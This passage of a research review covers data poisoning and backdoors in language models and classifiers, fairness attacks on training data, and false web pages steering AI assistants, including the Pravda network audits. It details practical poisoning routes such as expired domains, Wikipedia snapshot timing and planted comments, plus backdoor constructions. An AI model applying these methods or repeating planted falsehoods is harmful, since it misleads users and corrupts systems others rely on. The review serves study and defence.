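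The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. In these benchmarks, a model chooses between given answers to exam or research questions, whereas the reviewers found the harm in text that the models wrote freely. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' statements against a database of known medical relationships. Judging by their reported accuracy figures, about a fifth of the passages this check flagged were harmless.

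In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) poisoned a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, during fine-tuning. They used real hospital notes and three kinds of bad advice: discouraging vaccination, recommending dangerous drug combinations, and ordering unnecessary scans. For each kind, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on bad answers and another on sound ones.

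The bad answers had a large effect. The copy trained on sound vaccine advice recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients, and the poisoned copy for 20.4%. Recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. Yet the copies' scores on three medical benchmarks stayed fairly close:

| Fine-tuning task | Training answers | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Clean | 81.9% | 73.6% | 64.3% |
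| Vaccines | Poisoned | 78.9% | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| Drugs | Clean | 80.8% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Drugs | Poisoned | 80.2% | 71.7% | 61.2% |
| Scans | Clean | 80.2% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
| Scans | Poisoned | 81.5% | 72.7% | 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe these scores as being on the same level, which slightly overstates their similarity. The vaccine copy's 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA and the drug copy's 6.5-point drop on PubMedQA are both more than three times their approximate standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a hospital that buys a model has no clean version to compare it with. The poisoned drug copy scored 61.2% on PubMedQA and the clean scan copy scored 61.6%, so a buyer could not have told from those scores which one was dangerous. The poisoned scan copy scored higher than its clean version on all three tests.

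This adversary needed much more control than one who plants web pages. The copies in the table were fine-tuned on bad answers alone, and in a separate experiment the effect grew with the share of bad answers in the data. A dishonest supplier or employee could arrange such training, but a member of the public normally could not. Someone who distributes a modified model does not need training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false biomedical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's parameters, and its general performance on ordinary text stayed the same.

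### How outsiders get material into a training set

Most research on poisoning has assumed that the adversary can already alter the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider with little money or skill could do so.

The first method is to buy lapsed domains that appear in datasets of web addresses. In 2022, the team checked ten such image datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Earlier experiments had planted errors by poisoning about that proportion of the data. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

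The second way depends on timing. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an adversary could edit an article just before its turn. The snapshot would then keep the edit even after editors had removed it from the live page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an adversary could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

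Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed since the maintainers listed it. The team also added support for these checks to the most popular download tool. However, the checks also reject pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed again, and they can't catch a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainers first listed it. For Wikipedia, the team reported the problem and proposed visiting articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to reverse them.

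Hashes offer little protection for text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets. The archive records whatever is on a page when its crawler visits, including comments left by strangers. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

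The first is the share of 181,857 sampled pages on which Graf and colleagues detected comments. The second is the chance that the comment remains after software extracts the page's text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes a standard set of quality filters. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts. They give a range of 100,000 to one million, which is within the reach of automated posting. But they simulated the comments without posting any on real sites, where spam protection would probably stop some of them, and they tested only one set of filters.

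Graf and colleagues also tried rewriting web text with a language model before training. This removed gibberish like the text Souly and colleagues used, but it kept about two-thirds of the false claims in the test, so it would probably work less well against false medical articles.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then, opponents of AI have started running services that feed faulty text and code to the crawlers that collect training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such services and found 564 documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a public training set. In the code from one service, 66.5% of samples contained made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% of the code passed a public set of filters, close to the 95.0% for real code. Zhang and colleagues conclude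 that such filters select documents by their format and do not check whether the content is correct.

More than 250 documents have reached the archive, but it is misleading to compare them with the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, and all were used in training. Most of the 564 have been traced only as far as the archive, and nobody has shown that they changed a model. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no public record of anyone activating a dormant implant to make many agents cause damage together. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model with an untriggered backdoor looks the same as a model without one.

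### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that searching for triggers, instead of waiting for them, cannot work against some adversaries. In the paper's setting, the adversary is a contractor whom a customer pays to train a classifier.

Their first result applies to any model and uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign a message by computing a string that anyone can check, but nobody without the key can feasibly compute a valid one. The contractor adds a signature checker to the honest model g. The new model f treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, f gives the output the contractor wants, and otherwise it gives the same output as g. The theorem has two parts:

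- With the key, the contractor can change any input slightly so that f gives the output the contractor wants.
- Without the key, no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs has more than a negligible chance of finding an x for which f(x) ≠ g(x).

The trigger here is a valid signature. If each message has one valid signature of 256 bits, a random string matches it about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. A deliberate search does no better, because finding the trigger would mean forging a signature.

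The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the model's parameters and training data. It holds for certain methods that learn from random features. In these methods, a program draws many random functions of the input, then learns only how much weight to give each one. The contractor follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but secretly skews the random draw. No efficient test can distinguish the skewed draw from an unskewed one.

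Like most of cryptography, both results depend on unproven assumptions. The first assumes that secure digital signatures exist. One version of the second assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the geometry of high-dimensional grids.

The theorem assumes that the adversary carries out the training, so it does not show that a stranger can plant such a backdoor by publishing documents. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. In the first result, someone who can read the model's code or parameters might find the signature checker. The second result has been proved for random-feature methods, but not for the way developers train large language models. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect.

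Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues took up this last possibility in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). A simple case conveys the idea. Suppose the customer knows that the correct answers follow a linear rule h, so that h(x + r) = h(x) + h(r) for any x and r. To get the answer for x, the customer never shows x to the model. Instead, they draw a random r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract:

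f(x + r) − f(r)

If r is drawn so that x + r is as random as r, a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model intact, so the customer doesn't need to find out whether the model has a backdoor. Suppose f is wrong on at most a share ε of random inputs. Then f(x + r) and f(r) are each wrong with probability at most ε, so f(x + r) − f(r) equals h(x) with probability at least 1 − 2ε. For a model that is right 99% of the time, that is at least 98%, and the customer can do better by repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking the most common result.

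The method works because the customer knows something about the correct answers that the contractor cannot change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial function, or a function from one other class with a simple mathematical structure. Nobody knows a similar rule for deciding whether a comment is abusive or a benefits claim is fraudulent.

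## Why do fairness guarantees fail when someone tampers with the data?

A benefits office can measure its model's fairness gap, the difference in error rates between groups. It can also train the model under a fairness constraint, which keeps the gap on the training data below a chosen limit. Neither step protects claimants from an adversary, who can attack one group's inputs after the office has measured the gap, or poison the training data that the constraint relies on.

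### Equal error rates and unequal attacks

The classifier with 1,000 weak features was right 99.92% of the time on ordinary inputs and 0.08% of the time on attacked ones. Suppose it serves two groups of equal size and is equally accurate for both, so that its fairness gap is zero. An adversary then alters 5% of the inputs from group 1 and leaves group 0 alone:

accuracy for group 1 = 0.95 × 99.92% + 0.05 × 0.08% ≈ 94.9%

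overall accuracy = (99.92% + 94.93%) / 2 ≈ 97.4%

If the altered inputs are spread evenly over both labels, the fairness gap is now about 0.05. If they all have the same label, and half the group has that label, the adversary has altered 10% of the group's inputs with that label and the gap is about 0.10. Overall accuracy is 97.4% in both cases. An office that tracked only overall accuracy would see a drop of 2.5 points, which a change in the mix of claimants could also cause.

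Both groups were equally easy to attack here, but a model can leave one group far more exposed. Suppose the classifier judges group 1 as before but judges group 0 from only 10 features, each with a mean of 1 instead of 0.1. Without tampering, the accuracy formula, Φ(√d × (η − ε)), still gives 99.92% for both groups, because √10 × 1 and √1,000 × 0.1 are equal. If an adversary then moves every feature of every input by 0.2 against the label, accuracy falls to 99.4% in group 0 and to 0.08% in group 1. Measuring the fairness gap on ordinary data would not reveal this difference, because the gap there is zero.

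*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses the term robustness bias for cases where a model is easier to fool on some groups than on others. In its example, a model classifies the three classes in a small dataset about equally well, but one class lies much closer to the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer changes. Small alterations therefore push more of that class's members across the line. According to work cited in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), the difference persists even after adversarial training. The same paper argues that distance to the boundary is an incomplete measure of vulnerability, because an input can also be vulnerable if the model relies on its fine, high-frequency detail.

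A fairness constraint can make a model easier to manipulate by moving its decision boundary. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) argues that such constraints push the boundary towards the group whose members vary least, which reduces the average distance between the data and the boundary.

In an invented example, a classifier gives each input a score, and the developer treats the two classes as the groups whose error rates must match. Scores in class A average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores in class B average +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The developer can put the cut-off at 0, or at −1/3 to make the error rates equal. The adversary can move any score by 0.5 towards the other class.

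| Cut-off | Inputs | Errors in class A | Errors in class B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| −1/3 | Ordinary | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0 | Attacked | 15.9% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| −1/3 | Attacked | 36.9% | 20.2% | 28.6% |

On ordinary inputs, the shift removes a difference of 13.6 points and leaves the average error unchanged. Under attack, it raises the average error by about 5 points. But that increase applies only if members of both classes attack. In a spam filter, spammers disguise their messages and ordinary senders do not. If class B is the spam, the shifted cut-off is safer because it lets through 20.2% of disguised messages instead of 30.9%. Whether fairness and robustness conflict therefore depends on the threat model.

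### Poisoned data under a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint applies to the data the developer has, and an adversary may have supplied some of it. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) was the first detailed test of this weakness. It used COMPAS, a standard dataset of about 6,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, labelled by whether the police rearrested them within two years. The groups were Black and white defendants, and the models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features.

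The adversary knew the clean data and the training method and could add a poisoning set one tenth the size of the clean data. In the more restricted version, the adversary could only add real records chosen from a separate pool, with their labels unchanged. A dishonest official who decides which case files enter a database has this kind of power. The table shows the average fairness gap on clean test data over 100 runs, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09.

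| Limit on the gap in training | No attack | Random extra records | Chosen records, true labels | Chosen records, labels may be flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 0 (exact fairness) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Without an attack, the constraints made the models fairer. Under attack, the model with the strictest constraint became the least fair. When the adversary left the labels unchanged, the fairness gap rose from 0.07 to 0.53 for the model trained under exact fairness and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the model allowed a gap of at most 0.01 in training, but only from 0.21 to 0.26 for the unconstrained model. Adding random records did much less harm, so the damage came mostly from how the adversary chose its records.

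Fairness guarantees fail under tampering because a constraint on error rates gives small groups as much weight as large ones. Suppose 200 people in one group and 5,000 in another have the same true label. One extra mistake raises the error rate for that label by 0.5 percentage points in the small group and by 0.02 points in the large one, so a single record counts 25 times as much in the small group.

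Suppose an adversary adds 50 unusual records to the small cell, and the model gets all of them wrong. Even if it is right about all 200 genuine people, its error rate in that cell is 50 out of 250, or 20%. In the large cell, the same 50 records would have produced an error rate of about 1%. A training algorithm that must bring the gap to zero has two options. It can fit the unusual records, which distorts its predictions for genuine people who resemble them. Or it can make 1,000 mistakes in the large cell, so that both cells have an error rate of 20%. The gap on the training data is then zero, but among genuine people the error rate is zero in the small cell and about 20% in the large one, so the gap on clean data is 0.20.

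Chang and colleagues found much the same pattern. Their most effective attack put most of its records among Black defendants with the rarer label, the smallest subgroup. Models without a fairness constraint got almost all the poisoned records wrong, which means they treated those records as noise. Models held to a fairness gap of 0.01 got about 20% of them right, and nearly 40% when the poisoning set was a fifth the size of the clean data. The constrained models lost more accuracy on white defendants, the majority, while the unconstrained models lost more on Black defendants. With the larger poisoning set, the constrained models were barely more accurate than a program that always predicts the more common label.

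The experiment favoured the adversary by letting it add a kind of record that the other data lacked. On the full dataset, models did hardly better than always guessing the more common label, so Chang and colleagues removed the "hard examples", records that a model trained on everything got badly wrong, from the clean training data and the test data. They put these records in the adversary's pool. The effect may therefore be smaller on unfiltered data. The team found the same patterns on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, after filtering it in the same way.

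### Attacks aimed at fairness itself

The adversary in that study wanted to lower accuracy, and the unfairness was a side effect. Other adversaries may want unequal treatment and prefer accuracy to stay high, because developers watch it. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest that someone might profit from biased loan decisions, or might make a government model unfair to discredit it.

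*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes an attack on the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, this ratio should be at least 0.8, so if 60% of the privileged group get a favourable decision, at least 48% of the other group should. The attack adjusts each poisoned record step by step in the direction that makes the retrained model err most in the privileged group's favour and against the other group.

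On COMPAS, the attack made the model steadily more unfair as the poison increased, with a modest loss of accuracy. An adversary who could not see the model could design the poison using a substitute model, but above about 20% poison, the results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell enough to notice. Poison designed for logistic regression also worked well on support vector machines and naive Bayes models, two other simple classifiers. It had less effect on decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, and on random forests, which combine many such trees.

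Mehrabi and colleagues propose two ways to poison training data so that a model becomes less fair. The anchoring attack needs no optimisation. The adversary picks a real person and adds near copies of that person's record with the opposite label. Someone from the favoured group with a bad outcome gets copies with a good outcome, and someone from the other group with a good outcome gets copies with a bad one. The model then learns to treat similar people differently by group. The influence attack uses optimisation to create the poisoned records, and lets the adversary set the trade-off between accuracy and unfairness. It did the most damage to fairness on all three datasets tested, which covered credit, recidivism and drug use.

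Both studies also tried an established poisoning attack designed only to reduce accuracy, and it harmed fairness much less than attacks designed to harm fairness did. A developer who tests a model only against attacks on accuracy will therefore learn little about attacks on fairness.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, take the idea to its extreme. A model is as unfair as it can be when it ignores everything except the group, accepting every member of one and rejecting every member of the other. The fairness gap is then 1. Their attack finds records on which a substitute model does not yet behave this way and adds copies with labels that match the group. Chan and Tong prove that, with enough poison of a suitable kind, a naive Bayes model ends up deciding by group alone. They then attacked four types of model on three datasets, with gender as the protected attribute:

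| Model | German credit: accuracy / gap | Drug use: accuracy / gap | COMPAS: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 points / +0.453 | −40.5 points / +0.825 | −41.9 points / +0.775 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5 points / +0.828 | −24.4 points / +0.834 | −28.1 points / +0.770 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 points / +0.765 | −20.5 points / +0.729 | −30.6 points / +0.775 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5 points / +0.324 | −24.9 points / +0.749 | −4.4 points / +0.159 |

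The gap reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve cases, but this required as many poisoned records as clean ones. The paper calls the attack stealthy, which does not fit these results, since most developers would notice a loss of 20 to 40 points of accuracy. An extremely unfair model cannot be accurate on these datasets. Judging by how the labels are distributed between men and women, a model that decided by gender alone would classify 62% of people correctly in the credit data, 59% in the drug data and 51% in COMPAS.

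Milder attacks come closer to preserving accuracy. Chan and Tong also ran the anchoring attack for comparison, again with as many poisoned records as clean ones. In one version, they generated many candidate poisoning sets and kept the one that preserved accuracy best. For logistic regression on COMPAS, this raised the fairness gap by 0.336 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, a change nobody would notice. The same attack slightly reduced the gap for a decision tree on COMPAS and for logistic regression on the credit data. An attack can therefore make a model unfair with little loss of accuracy, but no published attack does so reliably across models and datasets. Chan and Tong did not test models trained under a fairness constraint.

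### How much fairness can survive corrupted data?

These attacks all target particular training methods, but *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves that no method can resist every attack. In its threat model, each training record has probability α of being marked, and the adversary can replace the marked records with anything. The adversary knows the true distribution, the clean data and the training method, while the developer sees only the corrupted data.

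One of their theorems concerns demographic parity, the requirement that both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Let P₀ be the minority's share of the population. For any training method there are situations in which, with a probability of at least one half, the resulting model is as accurate as possible and yet has

excess unfairness ≥ min( α / (2 × P₀), 1 )

Excess unfairness is how much wider the gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions is than under the best available model. If the adversary controls 1% of the records, the excess is at least 0.10 when the minority is 5% of the population and at least 0.50 when it is 1%. More data does not help, because the number of records the adversary controls grows with it.

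The proofs construct two different situations that produce the same data. Suppose there are two rare kinds of loan applicant, C and D. In the first situation, C applicants belong to the minority and deserve a loan, while D applicants belong to the majority and do not. In the second, C and D are reversed. Whichever situation is real, the adversary replaces records marked for tampering with records typical of the other, until the evidence for each is equally common. The developer therefore sees the same data in both situations. The only available models either approve C and refuse D or do the reverse, so any model the developer chooses is wrong in one of the situations, where it refuses the minority applicants who deserve a loan.

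The theorem applies to sets of models constructed to prove it. If the developer may also use a model that approves everyone, perfect demographic parity is always possible, though rarely useful. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that the harm need not be much worse than the theorem's limit. Given enough data, two natural training methods stay within a constant factor of that limit against any adversary of this kind.

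Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reply that the result depends on forcing the developer to pick from a fixed list of models. They let the developer add randomness, so that for a small share of people the system ignores the model and tosses a weighted coin. The developer can then correct a small apparent difference between groups without switching to a very different model. How much accuracy an adversary can still destroy depends on the definition of fairness:

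| Criterion | What must match between groups | Accuracy lost in the worst case | Scale of the loss if α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rate of favourable decisions | Proportional to α | 1% |
| Equal opportunity | Rate of favourable decisions among people who deserve one | Proportional to √α | 10% |
| Equalised odds | Error rates among people with each true label | Does not shrink with α | No small limit |

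The last column ignores constant factors. Requiring demographic parity adds almost nothing to the harm, since an adversary can cause a loss proportional to α even without this constraint. Equal opportunity is harder to protect. Suppose a model approves 95% of the deserving people in a small group, and a few false records make this look like 100%. To bring the apparent rate back down, the developer would have to pick out the false records. It may be easier to raise the rate to 100% in the large group too, even though this would wrongly approve many people.

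Equalised odds, the criterion behind the fairness gap, does worst. In a small enough group, the adversary can set both apparent error rates almost at will, and the developer then has to match them in the large group. Blum and colleagues give a formula for the related case of favourable decisions. If a group makes up a share r of the population, its apparent rate can move by up to

α / ( (1 − α) × r + α )

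With α at 1%, that is 2.0 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 16.8 points for a group that makes up 5% of it. This is the same small-cell problem, but here it applies to any training method.

The more hopeful results apply only to accuracy. Blum and colleagues require the model to be fair on the corrupted data, since the developer has no other data. A model can meet this requirement, lose little accuracy and still treat real people unequally.

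### Defences, and where fairness helps

Proposed defences cover only part of this threat. FR-Train, a method published by Roh and colleagues in 2020, trains models to be both fair and able to withstand corrupted data. As Konstantinov and Lampert point out, its tests covered specific attacks meant to reduce accuracy, so they are weak evidence that the method withstands attacks on fairness.

A newer method applies to federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without sharing their records. In a group of banks, for example, each bank trains on its own customers and sends only the updated model to a server, which averages the updates. A dishonest bank can send an update that is accurate but biased. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack of this kind by Kasyap and colleagues, in which one dishonest participant raised the difference in favourable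 decisions by up to 90%.

Fairis gives less influence to participants whose models are less fair. Each one reports a score F between 0 and 1, the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions among people who deserve one. Its weight in the average is

weight of participant k = (η − F_k) / sum over all participants j of (η − F_j)

Here η is a setting slightly above 1, unrelated to the feature mean in the earlier example. Suppose η is 1.01, a dishonest bank scores 0.85 and two honest banks score 0.22 each. The dishonest bank's weight is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.79 + 0.79), or about 9%, compared with 33% under equal weighting. The server also limits the size of every update, because otherwise the dishonest bank could offset its small weight by sending a huge update.

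Trivedi and colleagues tested attackers of varying strength, each alongside two honest participants. On a dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, the method cut an attacker's weight by 41% when the attacker's accuracy had barely changed, and by 54% when the attacker was stronger but still inconspicuous. On the Adult dataset, it failed against all but the strongest attacker, and weaker attackers received slightly more than a third of the weight. It failed because the honest participants' models were already so unfair that the attacker did not stand out. Even on the Taiwanese data, reducing the attacker's influence did not make the honest participants' models clearly fairer.

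The method also depends on participants reporting their scores honestly, which an adversary may not do. Even honest scores can mislead. Suppose one bank approves all of its 100 deserving applicants, of whom 99 are men, and another approves none of its 100, of whom 99 are women. Neither bank treats men and women differently, so both score a perfect 0. Together, they approve 99% of deserving men and 1% of deserving women, a gap of 0.98. Trivedi and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that a gap of this size can arise when every local score is zero. They also name a rival method, FairTrade, that may do better. In the study by Kasyap and colleagues, FairTrade's difference between groups on the Adult dataset was 0.049, compared with 0.442 for an older method, but Trivedi and colleagues did not compare FairTrade with their own method.

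A fairness constraint can also sometimes compensate for bad data. Chang and colleagues describe a result by Blum and Stangl about records that under-represent or mislabel one group. With unlimited data and a separate classifier for each group, training on the biased records under an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier for the true population.

Suppose a lender's records wrongly mark a random half of the creditworthy minority applicants as bad risks. A model trained on these records without a fairness rule may learn to refuse minority applicants. But the applicants still correctly marked as creditworthy are a random sample of all creditworthy minority applicants, so requiring the model to approve them at the same rate as creditworthy majority applicants also protects the mislabeled ones. If an adversary had chosen which records to mislabel, the remaining applicants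 would no longer be a random sample, and the same requirement could lead the model to make wrong decisions.

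## Can people change what AI assistants say by publishing false pages?

An adversary had to get records into an organisation's training data to make a classifier unfair, but may need only to publish a web page to change what an AI assistant tells people.

### Two routes from a page to an answer

A false page can change what an AI assistant says if the underlying model was trained on it or if the assistant retrieves it while answering a question.

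A new page can reach an assistant's answers very quickly through retrieval. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI search services in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* and saw one cite a new page within an hour. Reaching answers through training takes months or longer, because a crawler has to copy the page into an archive, the page has to get through the developer's filters, and the developer then has to train and release a model.

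The operator of an assistant can stop it from retrieving false pages by blocking the site that hosts them, although a page may continue to affect answers briefly after it is deleted. When Liu and colleagues deleted their test articles, several services kept citing them over the next four days. The effects of training are harder to undo, but doing so does not always require training the model again from the start. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes this as the only fix for a model trained on harmful content. However, when Graf and colleagues trained models to favour Boeing over Airbus, later fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the preference, though backdoors can survive such fine-tuning.

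It is often hard to tell from an answer which route a false claim took. A link shows that the assistant retrieved a page, but the assistant may have ignored its contents. An answer without links could come from either route.

### From Google bombs to data voids

People were gaming search engines long before AI assistants began to use them. In the talk *Your Data Is Being Manipulated*, danah boyd (2017), founder of the research institute Data & Society, described a case from 2003. After US senator Rick Santorum compared homosexuality to bestiality, the columnist Dan Savage asked readers for a way to memorialise the remark. One of them built a website that tied the senator's name to anal sex, and many people linked to it to raise its search ranking, a practice known as Google bombing. By 2017, $5 could buy followers or likes on almost any major social network. In the talk, boyd warned that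 the same loose groups of people, along with some governments, were turning their attention to the data companies use to train their systems, although most successful attacks were still happening in research.

A Google bomb has to outrank pages that already exist. This is much easier in a data void, a search topic on which little reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids in 2019 as a weakness of search engines, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots that search the web. Suppose an assistant reads the ten pages that best match a question. On a famous subject, ten false pages would have to outrank thousands of reliable ones. But if only two reliable pages mention a particular village, someone who publishes eight false ones can supply most of what the assistant reads.

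Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes how Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen and reported that he had been killed in a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. The Danish military denied that any such instructor existed. The report gave people a reason to ask about Hansen, whose name had previously been associated online only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Searches for the name therefore led to the false story, and several chatbots repeated it as fact.

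Some data voids exist only for machines, because AI systems can't reach the reliable articles that exist. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually put their articles behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey is free to fetch. Other voids arise in languages with less reliable material. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially prone to cite pro-Kremlin sites in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages.

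### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

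In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that the tactic was working. Its analysts asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network, each in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign actor" trying to generate misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

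Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test six weeks later and got a much lower figure. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard's report, three dealt with widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. They gave each prompt to each chatbot eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
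| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8% |

Part of the gap comes from NewsGuard's prompts. A third of them were written to produce misinformation, some with instructions for getting round the chatbots' safeguards. If all 150 of those prompts had produced misinformation and the other 300 had not, the result would still have been 33.3%. Some of the other prompts did lead to false answers, since six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" But NewsGuard published overall percentages and selected examples, which don't show how often a neutral question led to a false answer.

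However, the prompts cannot explain the whole difference from NewsGuard's result. Alyukov and colleagues got 160 of their answers using NewsGuard's prompts. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim were among those 160, the rate would be 13%, compared with NewsGuard's average of 33.55%. The choice of chatbots is unlikely to explain the rest on its own. If the four chatbots Alyukov and colleagues tested had also repeated false claims 5% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other six would have had to do so about 53% of the time to produce that average.

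Differences in scoring probably matter as well. An answer such as "Zelensky reportedly banned the app, though this is unconfirmed" would count as misinformation under NewsGuard's rule, but Alyukov and colleagues could have scored it as not supporting the claim. The two studies differ much less on links to Pravda sites, and scoring links takes little judgement. The chatbots may also have changed between the tests. Sadeghi reports that in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sources.

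NewsGuard has a commercial interest because it sells AI companies a service that supplies corrections to false claims and tracks the sites that spread them. It also withheld each chatbot's results and, according to Alyukov and colleagues, did not publish its full set of prompts. Alyukov and colleagues declared no competing interests, received no funding for the study and published their materials. However, their 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so they are weak evidence of how chatbots would answer other questions. Two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from one chatbot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences between the studies' designs could plausibly account for most of the gap in their results, but readers cannot work out from the published figures how much each difference contributed. Neither percentage is an estimate of what an ordinary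 user would see.

The studies also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids and find little evidence of grooming. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites came from narrow prompts, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. They add that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would focus on obscure stories.

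This is good evidence that assistants cite false pages where other coverage is thin, but it does not rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some of these data voids without targeting them, and an assistant could not have cited those pages if nobody had published them. Sadeghi, who believes the campaign is deliberate, also thinks it works best in data voids.

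### Audits of newer models

The largest test so far supports the lower figure. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used a system to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. An earlier version of the research, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), criticises previous audits for using few questions and not explaining how they chose them.

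Audits that look for weak spots still find many. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested two models on topics that the mainstream press had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. "Contested" is broader than "false", and two models are a small sample, but the result shows how much an audit's findings depend on its questions.

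The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a single source, a sanctioned Russian organisation called the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the research. Mistral responded that it takes disinformation extremely seriously and keeps improving its detection. OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content.

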